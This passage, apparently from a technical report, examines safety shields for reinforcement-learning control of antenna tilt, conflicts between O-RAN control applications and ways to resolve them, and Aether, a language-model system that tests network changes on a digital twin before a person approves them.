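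Nikou and colleagues block an action if it has a 10% probability of leading to a violating trace. If it considered only the next step, the shield would block "down" in the thin state and allow the other three actions. A shield that tolerated no risk would have to block both actions in the thin state. It would then also have to block "down" in the good state to keep the cell from becoming thin, so the antenna could never tilt down.

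### Results in simulation

Nikou and colleagues also used a simulated city with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users. For a formula about coverage, quality and interference, the share of safe states rose from 76% without the shield to 81.6% with it. In another comparison, apparently for a different formula, unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. In the first comparison, 18.4% of states were still unsafe with the shield on. Nikou and colleagues expect a cutoff below 10% to reduce that share further.

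With the shield, total reward rose by 68.5%, from 24,704 to 41,622.5. The printed reward formula never gives a positive number, so these totals must use some other scale. Nikou and colleagues suggest that the shield kept coverage and quality in a desirable range. Restricting a fully trained controller's actions can't increase its reward, so the shield was probably correcting a controller that was far from fully trained. It might add less reward to a better one.

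### How much the formal check guarantees

The model checker's result covers every trace in the estimated model, but the real network may behave differently. If the log contains ten tries of an action and none caused a hole, the true risk could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the risk is below 10% at that level takes 29 tries without a hole. Nikou and colleagues leave to future work guarantees that account for confidence in the model. Their log also came from a simulator, so even a perfect estimate would describe only the simulator.

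Dropping KPIs and dividing the rest into bins can hide a danger that the full data would reveal. In the example, tilting up in the thin state caused a hole in 2 of 100 tries. If both happened among the four tries made while a neighbouring site was down for maintenance, the risk in that situation would be about 50%, but the shield would still use 2% because the model doesn't include the neighbour's status. Nikou and colleagues also leave this loss of accuracy to later work. The method also handles each cell separately, so two neighbours could each make an approved change and together open a gap between them.

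Small risks also add up. In the example, the shield blocks any action with more than a 2% chance of causing a hole, but a controller that tilted down whenever the shield allowed it would have an 86% chance of causing at least one hole in a year of daily changes. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that shields which judge each action by a probability threshold don't guarantee a limit on the overall risk.

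They also prove that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and avoid interfering with any safe controller. Suppose busy and quiet evenings are equally likely, a risky tilt on either is certain to cause a hole, and the operator accepts a 50% chance of one. A controller that takes the risk only on busy evenings is safe by this standard, and so is one that takes it only on quiet evenings. But the shield observes only the evening that occurs. If it allows the risky tilt in both cases, it also allows a controller that always takes the risk and always causes a hole. To prevent this, it has to block at least one of the two safe controllers. Heck and colleagues propose a shield that builds up its permissions from logged histories and keeps the total risk within the limit, provided the model is right, but it may need very large logs before it allows much.

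The formula can also be wrong. Nikou and colleagues say one of theirs requires that interference, coverage and quality never degrade together. The printed version, □(¬sinrLow ∧ quaHigh ∧ covHigh), is much stricter because it requires all three to be good at every step. The 81.6% figure is for this formula, so its meaning depends on whether the software used the printed version or the one described. They say another formula ensures that the antenna never overshoots, or reaches too far into other cells. As printed, it requires only that the antenna eventually not overshoot, so a cell that avoids overshooting at one step complies even if it overshoots at every other step.

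Relaxing a formula changes the guarantee the operator gets. If □¬hole (there is never a coverage hole) has no safe trace, an engineer might settle for □◇¬hole (every hole eventually closes), which would allow a hole to last a week. Nikou and colleagues relaxed formulas by trial and error and were looking for a way to automate this. An engineer should still approve each weaker version, because otherwise the software could lower a safety limit it can't meet.

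### Safe learning in 2025 and 2026

Later work at Ericsson deals with uncertainty more directly. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) describes a method that starts from a tilt known to be safe and tries one new setting at a time. After each try, it updates a forecast of coverage for the other settings, with a wider error margin for settings unlike those already tried. It may try a setting only if the lower end of the forecast meets the coverage limit, so it is more cautious when it has little data. The 2021 shield has no such error margin.

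In Castell Blasco and Bouton's tests on 15 simulated networks, borrowing data from a similar cell let the software find the best tilt about seven tries sooner than the standard version of the method did. That could save about a week on a live network, where operators often measure results once a day. The safety guarantee is only probabilistic, and it depends on assumptions about how smoothly coverage changes with tilt.

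*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (Alizadeh, Giovanidis and colleagues, 2025) applies learning from logged data to the handover offset, the setting that kept oscillating in the railway station example. The controllers learned without further exploration and performed up to 7% better than the rule-based function in an evaluation that adjusted one pair of cells. For open RAN, *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that first moves a forbidden setting to a permitted value. For service targets that depend on radio conditions, the shield can instead replay a decision that earlier measurements showed to be safe. Replaying a decision works only to the extent that the old and new situations are alike.

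*SlicePlanner* (Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili, 2026) moved from simulation to a testbed with real radio transmissions and commercial 5G devices. The software adjusts how network slices share radio capacity, one setting at a time. It makes a change only if, under cautious estimates, every slice would meet its throughput and delay targets and the change wouldn't conflict with the software's rules. It then measures the result and restores the old setting if the change hasn't helped. The software reduced violations of the delay limits by up to 86% compared with fixed slices and 50% compared with reinforcement learning. However, some of its rules come from the same historical data as its estimates, so a gap in the data could weaken both.

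### What runs on live networks

Reinforcement learning has also controlled antenna tilt in live networks, with safeguards other than a shield. Ericsson's *AI*, an undated article, describes a trial with the operator MásMóvil in Malaga. The controller trained in a simulator first, then adjusted 127 of the area's 267 4G cells in eight rounds over five weeks while it continued to learn. Download speeds in busy hours rose by 12%, and congestion fell almost to zero. No expert intervened in the decisions or filtered the changes. The article describes no formal check, and the safeguards were the simulator training, small steps and a reward that included the effects on neighbouring cells.

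In a second trial, with Swisscom in the Ticino region, software calculated new transmission power levels entirely on an emulated copy of the network, and the team then applied them directly. After two rounds of power and tilt changes, transmission power was 20% lower and throughput 5.5% higher. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) describes the usual practice as training offline or in simulation, then allowing only limited, monitored learning on the live network. Both trials broadly fit this practice. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks* (2026) trains a tilt controller on data from both a digital twin and the physical network.

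Operators are also trying AI for link adaptation, which matches the coding of each transmission to the quality of the phone's signal. Orange Spain tested Ericsson's version on its live 5G network in Madrid in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial*. Optus has reported gains from link adaptation and coverage prediction on its live network, according to Blackman's *AI-RAN gets real* (2026). Mistakes in link adaptation are easier to tolerate than mistakes in tilt, because a poor coding choice spoils a brief transmission, while a poor tilt can leave a street without service until someone checks the next day's measurements.

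Ericsson also sells an rApp that uses reinforcement learning to control antenna tilt. According to the product page, it automates the whole process, including making the changes, but the page lists "Closed loop" as "No", which may mean that an engineer still has to approve or start the changes. The page doesn't mention a formal shield. Ericsson presents the temporal-logic shield as a research demonstration, and there is no public sign that any operator has used it on a live network.

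## Conflicts between control loops in O-RAN and zero-touch management

An operator that installs a tilt controller such as Ericsson's rApp may also install programs from other suppliers to save energy, steer traffic or divide capacity. All of them change the same base stations, and their developers usually haven't seen one another's code. The operator therefore needs a way to detect when the programs interfere and to decide which change goes ahead.

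### Two controllers, many applications

Open RAN divides the base station into parts that connect through published interfaces, so an operator can buy them from different companies. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, writes the specifications, which include two controllers that host third-party programs. The near-real-time controller runs xApps, whose control loops take between 10 milliseconds and one second. The non-real-time controller runs rApps, whose loops take longer than a second and may act only once an hour.

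xApps read measurements from the base stations and send back control messages, for example to raise a cell's power. The slower controller trains models and supplies the faster one with policies and forecasts. An rApp might set an energy target for a district overnight, while an xApp chooses the power of each cell from second to second.

Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025), in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, point out that developers must train and validate a learned xApp offline before deployment. This keeps out untrained models, but a supplier can't test its product alongside every combination of other products, because even twenty applications form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations.

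### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) draws them as graphs, with arrows from each application to the parameters it controls and from each parameter to the KPIs it affects. In an implicit conflict, an arrow also joins two parameters. The examples below involve resource blocks, the small units of radio capacity that a base station assigns to phones.

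| Conflict | Graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | energy xApp → transmit power ← coverage xApp | One xApp lowers a cell's power to save electricity while another raises it to reach more phones |
| Indirect | capacity xApp → resource blocks → download speed ← transmit power ← power xApp | The xApps control different parameters, but both parameters affect download speed |
| Implicit | spectrum xApp → bandwidth → resource blocks → slice speed, and slicing xApp → resource blocks | One xApp narrows the cell's bandwidth, which leaves fewer blocks for the other to divide among network slices |

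Load balancing and mobility robustness conflicted directly at the railway station because both changed the same handover offset. In the SOCRATES simulation, they conflicted indirectly because one function changed the offset and the other changed the hysteresis.

The symptoms of a conflict depend on timing. Two xApps that set the same parameter once a second can make it oscillate. If one acts every 0.1 seconds and the other every 5 seconds, the parameter holds the slower one's value at most 2% of the time. The network then looks stable, although the slower xApp has almost no effect.

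Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, complain that the official definitions are unclear, lack proper examples and make it hard to tell an indirect conflict from an implicit one. Researchers interpret the definitions differently. In Wadud and colleagues' example of an implicit conflict, a load-balancing xApp pushes phones into neighbouring cells while an energy xApp lowers those cells' power, so handovers fail. Sharma and colleagues' definition would make this an indirect conflict, because the handover offset and the power both affect handover failures. Wadud and colleagues' software uses another meaning, and labels a conflict implicit when its tables don't assign the changed parameter to any xApp. Detection rates for "implicit conflicts" in different papers may therefore measure different things.

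### Stopping a direct conflict

The near-real-time controller is supposed to contain a conflict-mitigation function. In the best-known design, every control message passes through this function before it reaches a base station. A detection component tracks recent decisions and looks for two that concern the same parameter. A resolution component then either rejects one, usually the one from the lower-priority xApp, or changes the value.

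According to Wadud and colleagues, the O-RAN Alliance's reports describe procedures for handling conflicts but don't prescribe an algorithm. A separate working group covers policies and configuration changes from rApps. The system can compare these before they reach the faster controller, then apply the operator's rules to accept one request, reject all of them, postpone them or notify the applications.

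*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and rejection with real radio transmissions. The test used one base station, three Samsung phones and two slices, A for priority customers and B for everyone else. Every ten seconds, two xApps set each slice's share of the resource blocks. The equal-share xApp gave each slice half. The priority xApp gave slice A the average of one half and the proportion of phones using it. With one phone on each slice, both xApps set equal shares. When a third phone joined slice A, the priority xApp raised that slice's share to (2/3 + 1/2)/2, or 58%, which conflicted with the 50% set by the equal-share xApp.

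The phones' download speeds kept fluctuating in ten runs without mitigation, but settled in ten runs with it, when the controller rejected the equal-share xApp's conflicting messages. Mitigation cut the average standard deviation by 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second, without reducing the mean speed. In one run without mitigation, the speed of the phone on slice B changed by a factor of more than two, although the slice's share moved only between 42% and 50%, so the repeated reallocation may itself have disturbed the connection.

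This is good evidence that rejecting messages stops an oscillation. But the rule ignored the equal-share xApp whenever it disagreed, and the operator could have got much the same result by not installing it. Sharma and colleagues add that operators using a fixed priority order have no guidance on how to choose it or what to do when the applications' goals change.

### Finding the less obvious conflicts

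Software can find a direct conflict by comparing lists of parameters. To find the other two types, it needs a list of which parameters affect which KPIs, and nobody has a complete one.

*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) checks for conflicts before an application goes live. It runs each application in a sandbox, a test network separate from the real one, with different numbers of phones, signal conditions and traffic loads. The sandbox is Colosseum, a large emulator that imitates radio channels and sends the signals through cables. *PACIFISTA* records the distribution of each parameter and KPI, and uses these distributions to predict which applications will conflict and how badly.

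One of its measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose download speed is below 10 megabits per second in 20% of the measurements with one application running, and in 65% with another. The gap at that speed is 45 percentage points, so the distance is at least 0.45. If the severity exceeds the operator's threshold, the system blocks an application or removes one already running.

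According to Wadud and colleagues, PACIFISTA's sandbox tests showed that an xApp for maximising throughput and one for saving energy could halve throughput when their decisions began to oscillate. However, the distributions that PACIFISTA compares leave out timing. If two xApps each chose high power half the time, but always at opposite moments, their power settings would have identical distributions and a distance of zero, even though the settings never matched. The profiles also cover only the conditions tested.

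*XAI4C* (Varshney, Mungari and colleagues, 2025) detects conflicts using explainable AI, a set of techniques for estimating which inputs influenced a model's output. In two case studies on network slicing, it was up to 30% more accurate than PACIFISTA and needed 41% fewer samples.

*Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (2024) uses a graph neural network, a model that learns from objects and the links between them, to recover hidden links in the conflict graph among applications, parameters and KPIs. Sharma and colleagues object that its evaluation assumes a bell-shaped relationship between parameters and KPIs, which real networks may not have.

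Wadud and colleagues trained three models to classify conflicts in synthetic networks with 5 to 50 xApps, each covering a million time steps. They then simulated 13 cells and 117 phones in central Dublin, where an energy xApp and a mobility xApp competed over transmit power. The models took about 0.12 milliseconds to classify a conflict, compared with 0.41 milliseconds for hand-written rules. Two of the models matched the rules' classifications every time.

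Those results are weaker than they look. The rules also generated the training and test labels, so a perfect score means that a model copies the rules, including any mistakes. The rules also take only 0.41 milliseconds, about 4% of the shortest xApp loop. Wadud and colleagues expect rules to become too slow with hundreds of xApps and thousands of parameters, which is plausible, but they tested no more than 50 xApps.

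High accuracy can also hide missed conflicts, because over 90% of the entries in the synthetic data contain no conflict. With ten xApps and a medium level of conflict, the basic graph model was 97% accurate, but its average F1 score, which penalises missed cases and false alarms and counts each class equally, was only 67%. Adding artificial examples of the rare classes to the training data raised the F1 score to almost 100%.

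Sharma and colleagues try to measure how strongly each parameter affects a KPI. In 1,000 simulated episodes with one base station and one phone, they set the power, bandwidth, number of resource blocks and number of antennas at random. On average, each extra decibel of power raised spectral efficiency (the data carried per unit of bandwidth) by 0.0025, and each extra megahertz of bandwidth lowered it by 0.0032. On those figures, an xApp that widened the channel by 8 megahertz would cancel the gain from another that added 10 decibels of power.

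Such estimates would help an operator decide which conflicts matter, but no xApps ran in the experiment, and the random settings made cause and effect easy to separate. On a live network, xApps change settings in response to conditions. If an xApp raises power whenever a cell is crowded, high power will appear in the logs alongside slow downloads, and the extra power may seem to cause them. The method corrects for causes like crowding only if someone has measured them and included them in the graph.

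### Choosing a better compromise

Once the controller has found a conflict, it may do better than always favouring the same application. Cinemre and colleagues use a scheduler that decides which xApps are active. They simulated four radio units and 16 moving users, with one xApp controlling power and another assigning resource blocks. Each had trained with the other resource divided equally. Running both at once reduced performance by 5% when users moved slowly and traffic was light, and by 16% when they moved fast and traffic was heavy. The severity of a conflict can therefore depend on network conditions, which is an argument against blocking an application permanently.

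The scheduler is also a learned program. Every ten steps of 100 milliseconds, it chooses which xApps to run based on the users' average speed and the amount of traffic. When it could run only one or both of the two learned xApps, it did better than the uncoordinated pair but worse than a single xApp. It did best after the team added two simple xApps that divide power or blocks equally, probably because it could then recreate the conditions in which each learned xApp had trained. However, the design does not rule out a harmful combination if conditions differ from those in training.

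*COMIX* (Giannopoulos, Spantideas and colleagues, 2025) tries competing proposals on a network digital twin and applies the one that scores best. Cinemre and colleagues doubt that a twin could evaluate every proposed value quickly enough, and note that the method relies heavily on the twin's accuracy.

Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, address the accuracy problem in a method from July 2026. In their scenario, an energy xApp requests a power of 0.01 watts for a cell, and a coverage xApp requests 40 watts. An arbiter can choose either value or one of 19 levels in between. It scores each level by its utility:

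U = T − wP

Here T is the total throughput of seven cells in megabits per second, P is the cell's power in watts, and w is the weight the operator gives to saving energy. The twin predicts U for all 21 levels, and the arbiter applies the level with the highest prediction. It then measures the actual U and updates a running error:

new error = 0.7 × old error + 0.3 × |predicted U − measured U|

The arbiter follows the twin as long as the running error is below 1. Otherwise it returns to the level with the highest U it has measured so far. If the twin's predictions are consistently off by 2, the arbiter stops following it after two rounds. If they are off by 1.2, it stops after six rounds, and if they are off by 0.9, it never stops.

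Almohammedi and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 42 phones near the edges of their cells, repeated with 20 random seeds. Each run began with ten rounds in which the twin was perfect. For the next 30 rounds, the twin's estimates of the neighbouring cells' power were off by up to 10 decibels. The table shows the results for the largest error, with a low weight on energy. Regret is the utility lost compared with the best of the 21 levels.

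| Arbiter | Regret | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the twin until its error grows too large | 0.55 | about 64 Mbit/s |
| Always follows the twin, as in COMIX | 11.19 | about 53 Mbit/s |

The new method's average regret across all the twin errors and energy weights was 0.017, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result. The arbiter that always followed the twin had a regret of 0.159. Granting the energy xApp's request every time gave 0.046, so always following an inaccurate twin was worse than not using one.

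The test favoured the method in several ways. The twin and the "live" network came from the same simulator and differed only in the error the team introduced. The team also chose the threshold of 1 using the same runs whose results it reports. The fallback was reliable because the arbiter had found it while the twin was perfect and because the best power level barely changed. On a real network, the highest recorded utility might come from three in the morning, and the arbiter could return to that power level during the evening rush. The arbiter also measures the twin's error only at the power level it applies, so the twin could be accurate at that level but wrong about a better one.

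The utility formula has no minimum for coverage. A power level that leaves a few phones without service could still have the highest total throughput, so even a perfect twin wouldn't make this a safety check.

### Loops in different domains

ETSI's zero-touch architecture has the same problem on a larger scale, because its closed loops run in separate management domains. The end-to-end domain delegates part of a goal to each domain below it, and a loop that can't meet its part escalates the failure to the end-to-end domain.

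In the hospital example, transport had 5 of the 15 milliseconds and the core had 4. Suppose a link fails and the best remaining transport route takes 6 milliseconds. The transport loop might first try to move other traffic out of the way. If that doesn't help, it reports the problem, and the end-to-end loop could lower the core's limit from 4 milliseconds to 3. If no division of the 15 milliseconds works, an engineer has to decide whether to relax the overall limit.

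Delegation lets each domain act quickly without information about how the others work, but it can miss side effects between domains. For example, an energy loop in the radio domain might switch off a lightly used cell near the hospital. Its phones would move to a neighbouring cell whose transport link was almost full. The energy loop would meet its goal, but the transport loop would escalate the problem only after network delay at the hospital had risen.

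Belter and Głąbowski say that zero-touch frameworks focus on expressing objectives and checking whether the network meets them. These frameworks don't provide a general way to check arbitrary combinations of controllers while they run. Belter and Głąbowski also cite a survey of zero-touch management that describes the lack of such checks across domains as a main barrier to full autonomy.

### When an approval expires

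A correct approval can also go out of date before the change takes effect. Statesman had a version of this problem, because a switch could fail just after the monitor read its state. In September 2026, Belter and Głąbowski proposed a more general remedy.

In one example, an energy controller detects low traffic and proposes switching off carrier X, one of the frequencies on which a cell transmits. The proposal assumes that traffic will stay below a threshold, that the remaining capacity is sufficient and that no other controller needs the carrier. A check confirms these assumptions and approves the change. Before the carrier is switched off, a second controller forecasts a rise in demand and requests more capacity. Both controllers have worked correctly, but the assumptions behind the approval no longer hold.

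Belter and Głąbowski would therefore store each decision d as three items:

d = (a, α, δ)

The action a is to switch off the carrier. The assumptions α are the conditions that must be true for the action to be acceptable. The dependencies δ are the resources, constraints and other controllers that the decision relies on. The decision remains valid at time t only if the network's state still satisfies α and δ remains within acceptable limits. A separate layer sits between the controllers and the network, monitors both conditions, and can respond in five ways.

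| Response | What happens to carrier X |
|---|---|
| Accept | It goes off as planned |
| Modify | It stays on at lower power |
| Delay | It stays on until the peak has passed |
| Reject | It stays on, and the energy controller's request ends there |
| Roll back | It comes back on, if it was already off when the forecast arrived |

The layer would choose according to the controllers' priorities, the possible harm, how easily it could reverse the action and the time available. In the example, service comes before energy saving, so the layer lowers the carrier's power instead of switching it off. The layer would need to store a way to undo each change, or have a plan to compensate for changes it can't simply reverse.

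In runtime assurance, an independent component supervises a complicated controller while it runs. In the Simplex architecture, a simpler controller takes over when the advanced one might behave unsafely. Researchers have extended this approach to neural networks and groups of agents. A telecom network is harder to protect this way because its controllers have different goals and timescales, and no single simple controller could take over for all of them.

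A learned controller usually can't list its assumptions. Belter and Głąbowski suggest four sources for them: the operator's rules, a record of conditions at the time of the decision, explainable AI, and the controller's past results in similar conditions. The record of conditions seems the most practical because it works without access to the model. When information is incomplete, the layer might treat a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. Traffic in a cell changes every second, so strict limits on change would cancel many good decisions, while loose limits would keep some bad ones in force. Belter and Głąbowski don't say how to set these limits.

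The checks must also finish within the control loop's time limit. If a loop has 100 milliseconds, and the controller needs 60 to decide and the base station needs 25 to apply the change, at most 15 remain for the checks. The layer would make simple comparisons in that time and do deeper analysis in the background for later decisions. If it couldn't resolve a conflict in time, it would reject the lower-priority action.

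Belter and Głąbowski report no experiments on their proposal and leave its delay and its behaviour in large networks for others to measure. The Huawei system for AI agents also rechecks the conditions behind an approval, but it offers only indirect support. In a real network, the layer can monitor only the dependencies it has on record. Implicit conflicts arise from dependencies that nobody has noticed, so the layer would probably miss many of them until something had gone wrong.

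### Guarantees and predictions

All these methods limit what reaches the network, but most of their promised benefits depend on predictions about radio performance. The table separates these limits from the promised benefits, assuming that the software works as designed and no application can bypass it.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Priority between xApps | The lower-priority xApp can't overwrite a parameter while the other's decision is in force | Nothing, so the remaining setting may be a poor one |
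| Sandbox profiling | A blocked application can't act | How the accepted applications will behave together |
| Scheduling | An inactive xApp can't act | Which combination will perform best |
| Learned conflict graph | Nothing | Which applications conflict |
| Twin with a fallback | Power stays between the two requested values | Which level is best, and whether the fallback still works |
| Recorded assumptions, if built | A change doesn't go ahead once the layer has detected that a recorded assumption is false | Whether the list of assumptions is complete |

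The guarantees cover only parameters or permissions to act, not KPIs such as dropped calls. KPIs can't be computed from a map of the network, unlike the server connections that Statesman checked.

An operator could still write invariants for parameters and apply them to the combined proposals of all its xApps and rApps. One invariant might require every site to keep at least one carrier on. A program could check this by counting the active carriers, and would stop one application from switching off carrier X while another took carrier Y down for repair. Almohammedi and colleagues describe a similar framework, Safety Copilot, which checks AI-generated actions against fixed safety constraints before they reach the network and can return to a configuration that has already passed the checks. Enforcing the one-carrier rule this way would guarantee that the site keeps transmitting, but not that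 every phone nearby can receive the signal.

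## Aether: vetting changes in a network digital twin

The digital twins in the previous section predicted radio performance, which depends on interference and on where people move. A wired network is easier to model, because a program can work out routes and filters from the routers' configurations. In April 2026, engineers at Cisco and Swisscom published Aether, which tests candidate changes on a twin of a wired network before a person approves them. Language models plan and run the tests.

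### What a network digital twin contains

*Network Digital Twin (NDT)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes five elements of a network digital twin. The twin holds data about the network, such as configurations and traffic measurements, and models that calculate how the network would behave. A mapping keeps the twin matched to the network. Interfaces connect the twin to the network and to the programs that use it, and logic turns the results into a diagnosis or a recommended change. The mapping is the main difference between a twin and an ordinary simulator, but it doesn't have to work in real time, and engineers can disconnect the twin from live data while they test a configuration.

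Zhou and colleagues also show where a twin fits in the intent lifecycle. An outer loop detects that the live network is not meeting an intent. An inner loop then tries remedies on the twin until one works, and the outer loop applies that remedy to the live network. The lifecycle diagram in RFC 9315 has no such trial between planning a change and making it.

Like RFC 9315, the document is informational and comes from the same IRTF research group. Version 13 of the draft is dated 1 July 2026. According to the IRTF's *Shepherd writeup*, the group's final call for comments ended in January with no objections, but the IRTF's steering group still had to review the text. The draft lists using twins to check AI agents' actions as a subject for future research.

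### Four ways to build one

The table expands on the four methods that Auge and colleagues rank by realism.

| Type of twin | How it works | Size of network | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model | A program calculates routes and filters from the configurations | Large | No traffic volumes |
| Simulation | A program imitates traffic and calculates delay and loss | Medium | Needs a map and routes from another tool |
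| Emulation | The routers' own software runs on ordinary servers | Small | Needs a lot of computing power |
| Physical copy | Real routers run in a laboratory | Smallest | Covers only part of the network |

Emulation now takes fewer computing resources. In the Google paper *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 60 emulated routers on one server and 1,000 on a cluster of 17. A copy of 30 routers from Google's network took 12 to 17 minutes to start, and its routes settled about three minutes after the team loaded the configurations and recorded routes.

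But each run shows only one situation. Suppose a 30-router network has 60 links. At three minutes per run, testing every single link failure would take three hours of computing, every pair of failures about four days, and every set of three about ten weeks. Engineers can spread the runs over more servers, but there are soon too many combinations to test this way. Some mathematical models can cover all of them in one calculation.

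### The graph and its snapshots

Aether represents the network as a graph. Each device has a node in the base layer that links to nodes in other layers for its interfaces, routes, filters and performance. In the four-router example, R3's node would link to the filter that discards emergency calls. The graph uses OpenConfig, a data format that works across manufacturers, so agents can query every router the same way.

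Data from the live network enters the graph periodically. For a candidate change, Aether uses Batfish, an open-source program that calculates routes from router configurations. Aether builds only the layers that a test needs.

Like Statesman, Aether borrows from git. A snapshot is a complete view of the network at one moment. The main branch follows the live network, and each candidate change gets its own branch. Aether computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for every layer of every device, so it can detect when a candidate and the main branch have both changed the same layer. The candidate then has to be rebuilt on the newer snapshot and retested. When a layer changes, Aether also re-evaluates the layers that depend on it.

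Comparing fingerprints works well for two edits to the same filter. It is less helpful for two edits on different devices that are safe separately but harmful together, like the two switch shutdowns in Statesman's pod. Aether would have to test the merged network again to catch those.

### The agents and their tools

Aether has five AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- The assistant talks to the engineer and hands out tasks.
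- The query agent translates questions into database queries on the graph.
- The impact agent works out which devices and services a change could affect.
- The test planner writes the test plan.
- The test executor chooses a tool for each test, runs it and reports the result.

Most of the tools are conventional programs. Batfish calculates whether one address can reach another, finds routing loops, searches filters and compares two snapshots. A query on the graph checks that the devices on a link have the same maximum packet size. To estimate performance, the executor can use a simulator or RouteNet, a neural network that predicts delay and loss. Diffy flags unusual configurations.

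Bilal and colleagues would let a language model draft a change and leave the decision to gates it can't bypass. Aether is almost the reverse, because an engineer or some other software writes the change and the language models are part of the gate.

### One change from ticket to approval

One of the test cases reproduces a past incident at a major internet provider. Routers often advertise a single summary route in place of many specific ones, which keeps routing tables short. The provider was moving a summary route from one router to another. The new router advertised the summary but lacked some of the specific routes behind it. Because the core routers split traffic between the two, half the flows went to the new router, which dropped them.

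In Aether, such a change goes through these steps:

1. An engineer describes the purpose in a ticket: move the summary route to the new router.
2. The impact agent queries the current snapshot and lists the affected devices and the risks.
3. The test planner writes the tests. For this change, experts wanted to check that the summary route is advertised, that the specific routes stay hidden, and that unrelated traffic is unaffected.
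4. An engineer, or automation outside Aether, writes the new configurations.
5. Aether builds a snapshot from them, and the test executor runs the plan.
6. If a test fails, the engineer revises the change and submits it again.
7. If the tests pass, a person reads the report and decides whether to apply the change.

A standard test that sends one flow through the network would have passed half the time. Aether's agents used the stated purpose of the change to write more specific tests, such as checking whether a particular route was present.

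### Eight scenarios and many false alarms

Auge and colleagues first tested Aether on eight kinds of change. For each, a network expert, with help from generative AI, wrote a request and the correct answers. A language model reworded the request three times to see whether phrasing mattered. The team also prepared one correct and one faulty candidate, and ran every combination ten times.

In the table, precision is the share of blocked candidates that were faulty. The last column is calculated from the two before it. If Aether blocks a share d of faulty candidates with precision p, and half of all candidates are faulty, it also blocks d(1 − p)/p of the correct ones.

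| Change | Fault | Faulty changes blocked | Precision | Correct changes blocked (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router maintenance | Backup path doesn't work | 60% | 67% | 30% |
| Firewall update | New rule breaks a policy | 90% | 56% | 70% |
| Filter rewrite | New filter isn't equivalent to the old one | 100% | 62% | 60% |
| Packet-size change | Devices disagree on the largest packet | 100% | 62% | 60% |
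| Local network migration | Devices aren't changed consistently | 100% | 56% | 80% |
| Provider link migration | Performance target missed | 100% | 69% | 45% |
| Sharing routes between domains | Routing loop | 100% | 56% | 80% |
| Route summary | Traffic disappears | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Average | | 94% | 64% | 55% |

Aether caught most of the faults, but it also blocked more than half of the correct changes. False alarms would make up a larger share of the blocked changes in daily use, where most changes are correct. If 50 out of 1,000 changes were faulty, Aether would block 47 of those and about 520 of the correct ones, or about eleven false alarms for each fault caught. Engineers who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss real alarms, as Nokia's engineers did at Optus.

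Precision rises to 89% if you count only the test aimed at the main fault. That shows the agents usually understood the problem, but an engineer checking a new change doesn't know in advance which test matters most. Many false alarms came from tests that needed data the graph didn't have.

Aether missed the broken backup path in 40% of runs. This was its weakest detection result and the most worrying, because live monitoring wouldn't catch that fault in time either.

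### The two incidents at an internet provider

The paper's abstract gives more impressive figures of 100% error detection, 92–96% coverage and a running time of 6–7 minutes. These apply only to two past incidents, which the team replayed on a laboratory copy of the provider's network with 25 routers and over 30,000 lines of configuration. One was the lost summary route. In the other, two routing domains exchanged routes so that those each learned from the other looked native, and each domain took back its own routes and created loops.

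| Measure | Routing loop | Lost summary route |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty candidates blocked | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 57% | 90% |
| Experts' requirements covered by a test | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Tests relevant to a requirement | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Running time | 414 seconds | 395 seconds |

If half the candidates were faulty here too, Aether blocked about three quarters of the correct ones in the loop case and one in nine in the other case. The incidents involve the same two kinds of fault as the last two scenarios, so they make the evaluation more realistic but not much more varied.

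Aether is fast compared with manual laboratory tests, and its running time suits planned changes. It would be too slow for an application that needs to shut down a faulty switch, a change Statesman could usually approve within ten seconds. Tools took 55% of the running time and agents took the rest. The query agent accounted for about two thirds of the agents' time. The evaluation reports running time but not the cost of the language model calls.

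Auge and colleagues trace most of the precision problems in the two incidents to the query agent, which wrote incorrect database queries or misread the answers. Before giving Aether more autonomy, they want to improve this agent, expand the data in the graph, and add guardrails and monitoring for the agents. They also call for larger benchmarks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

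### A missing test

When Batfish finds that every packet from A reaches B, the result is exact for all packets in its model. The performance tools give less certain results, since the simulator tests particular traffic demands and RouteNet produces an estimate. Each tool runs only if an agent calls it, and a language model selects the tests in the plan.

The planner sometimes left out important tests. In 25% of runs on the routing loop, it omitted the test of end-to-end connectivity, and in 11% of runs on the summary route, it omitted the test that specific routes stay hidden. Aether still blocked every faulty candidate, because other tests in the plan exposed the same fault. Without those other tests, the change would have passed. The engineer would have received a report with no failures, and the missing test would have been as easy to overlook as the missing step in the Optus procedure.

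The coverage figures don't give an engineer grounds for confidence in a new change either. The team could calculate them because experts had used the investigation of each incident to list the necessary tests, and no such list exists for a new change.

An operator could generate several plans and combine them. If each plan had an independent 25% chance of omitting a given test, all three of three plans would omit it 1.6% of the time. But plans from the same language model are unlikely to be independent, and the extra tests would cause more false alarms.

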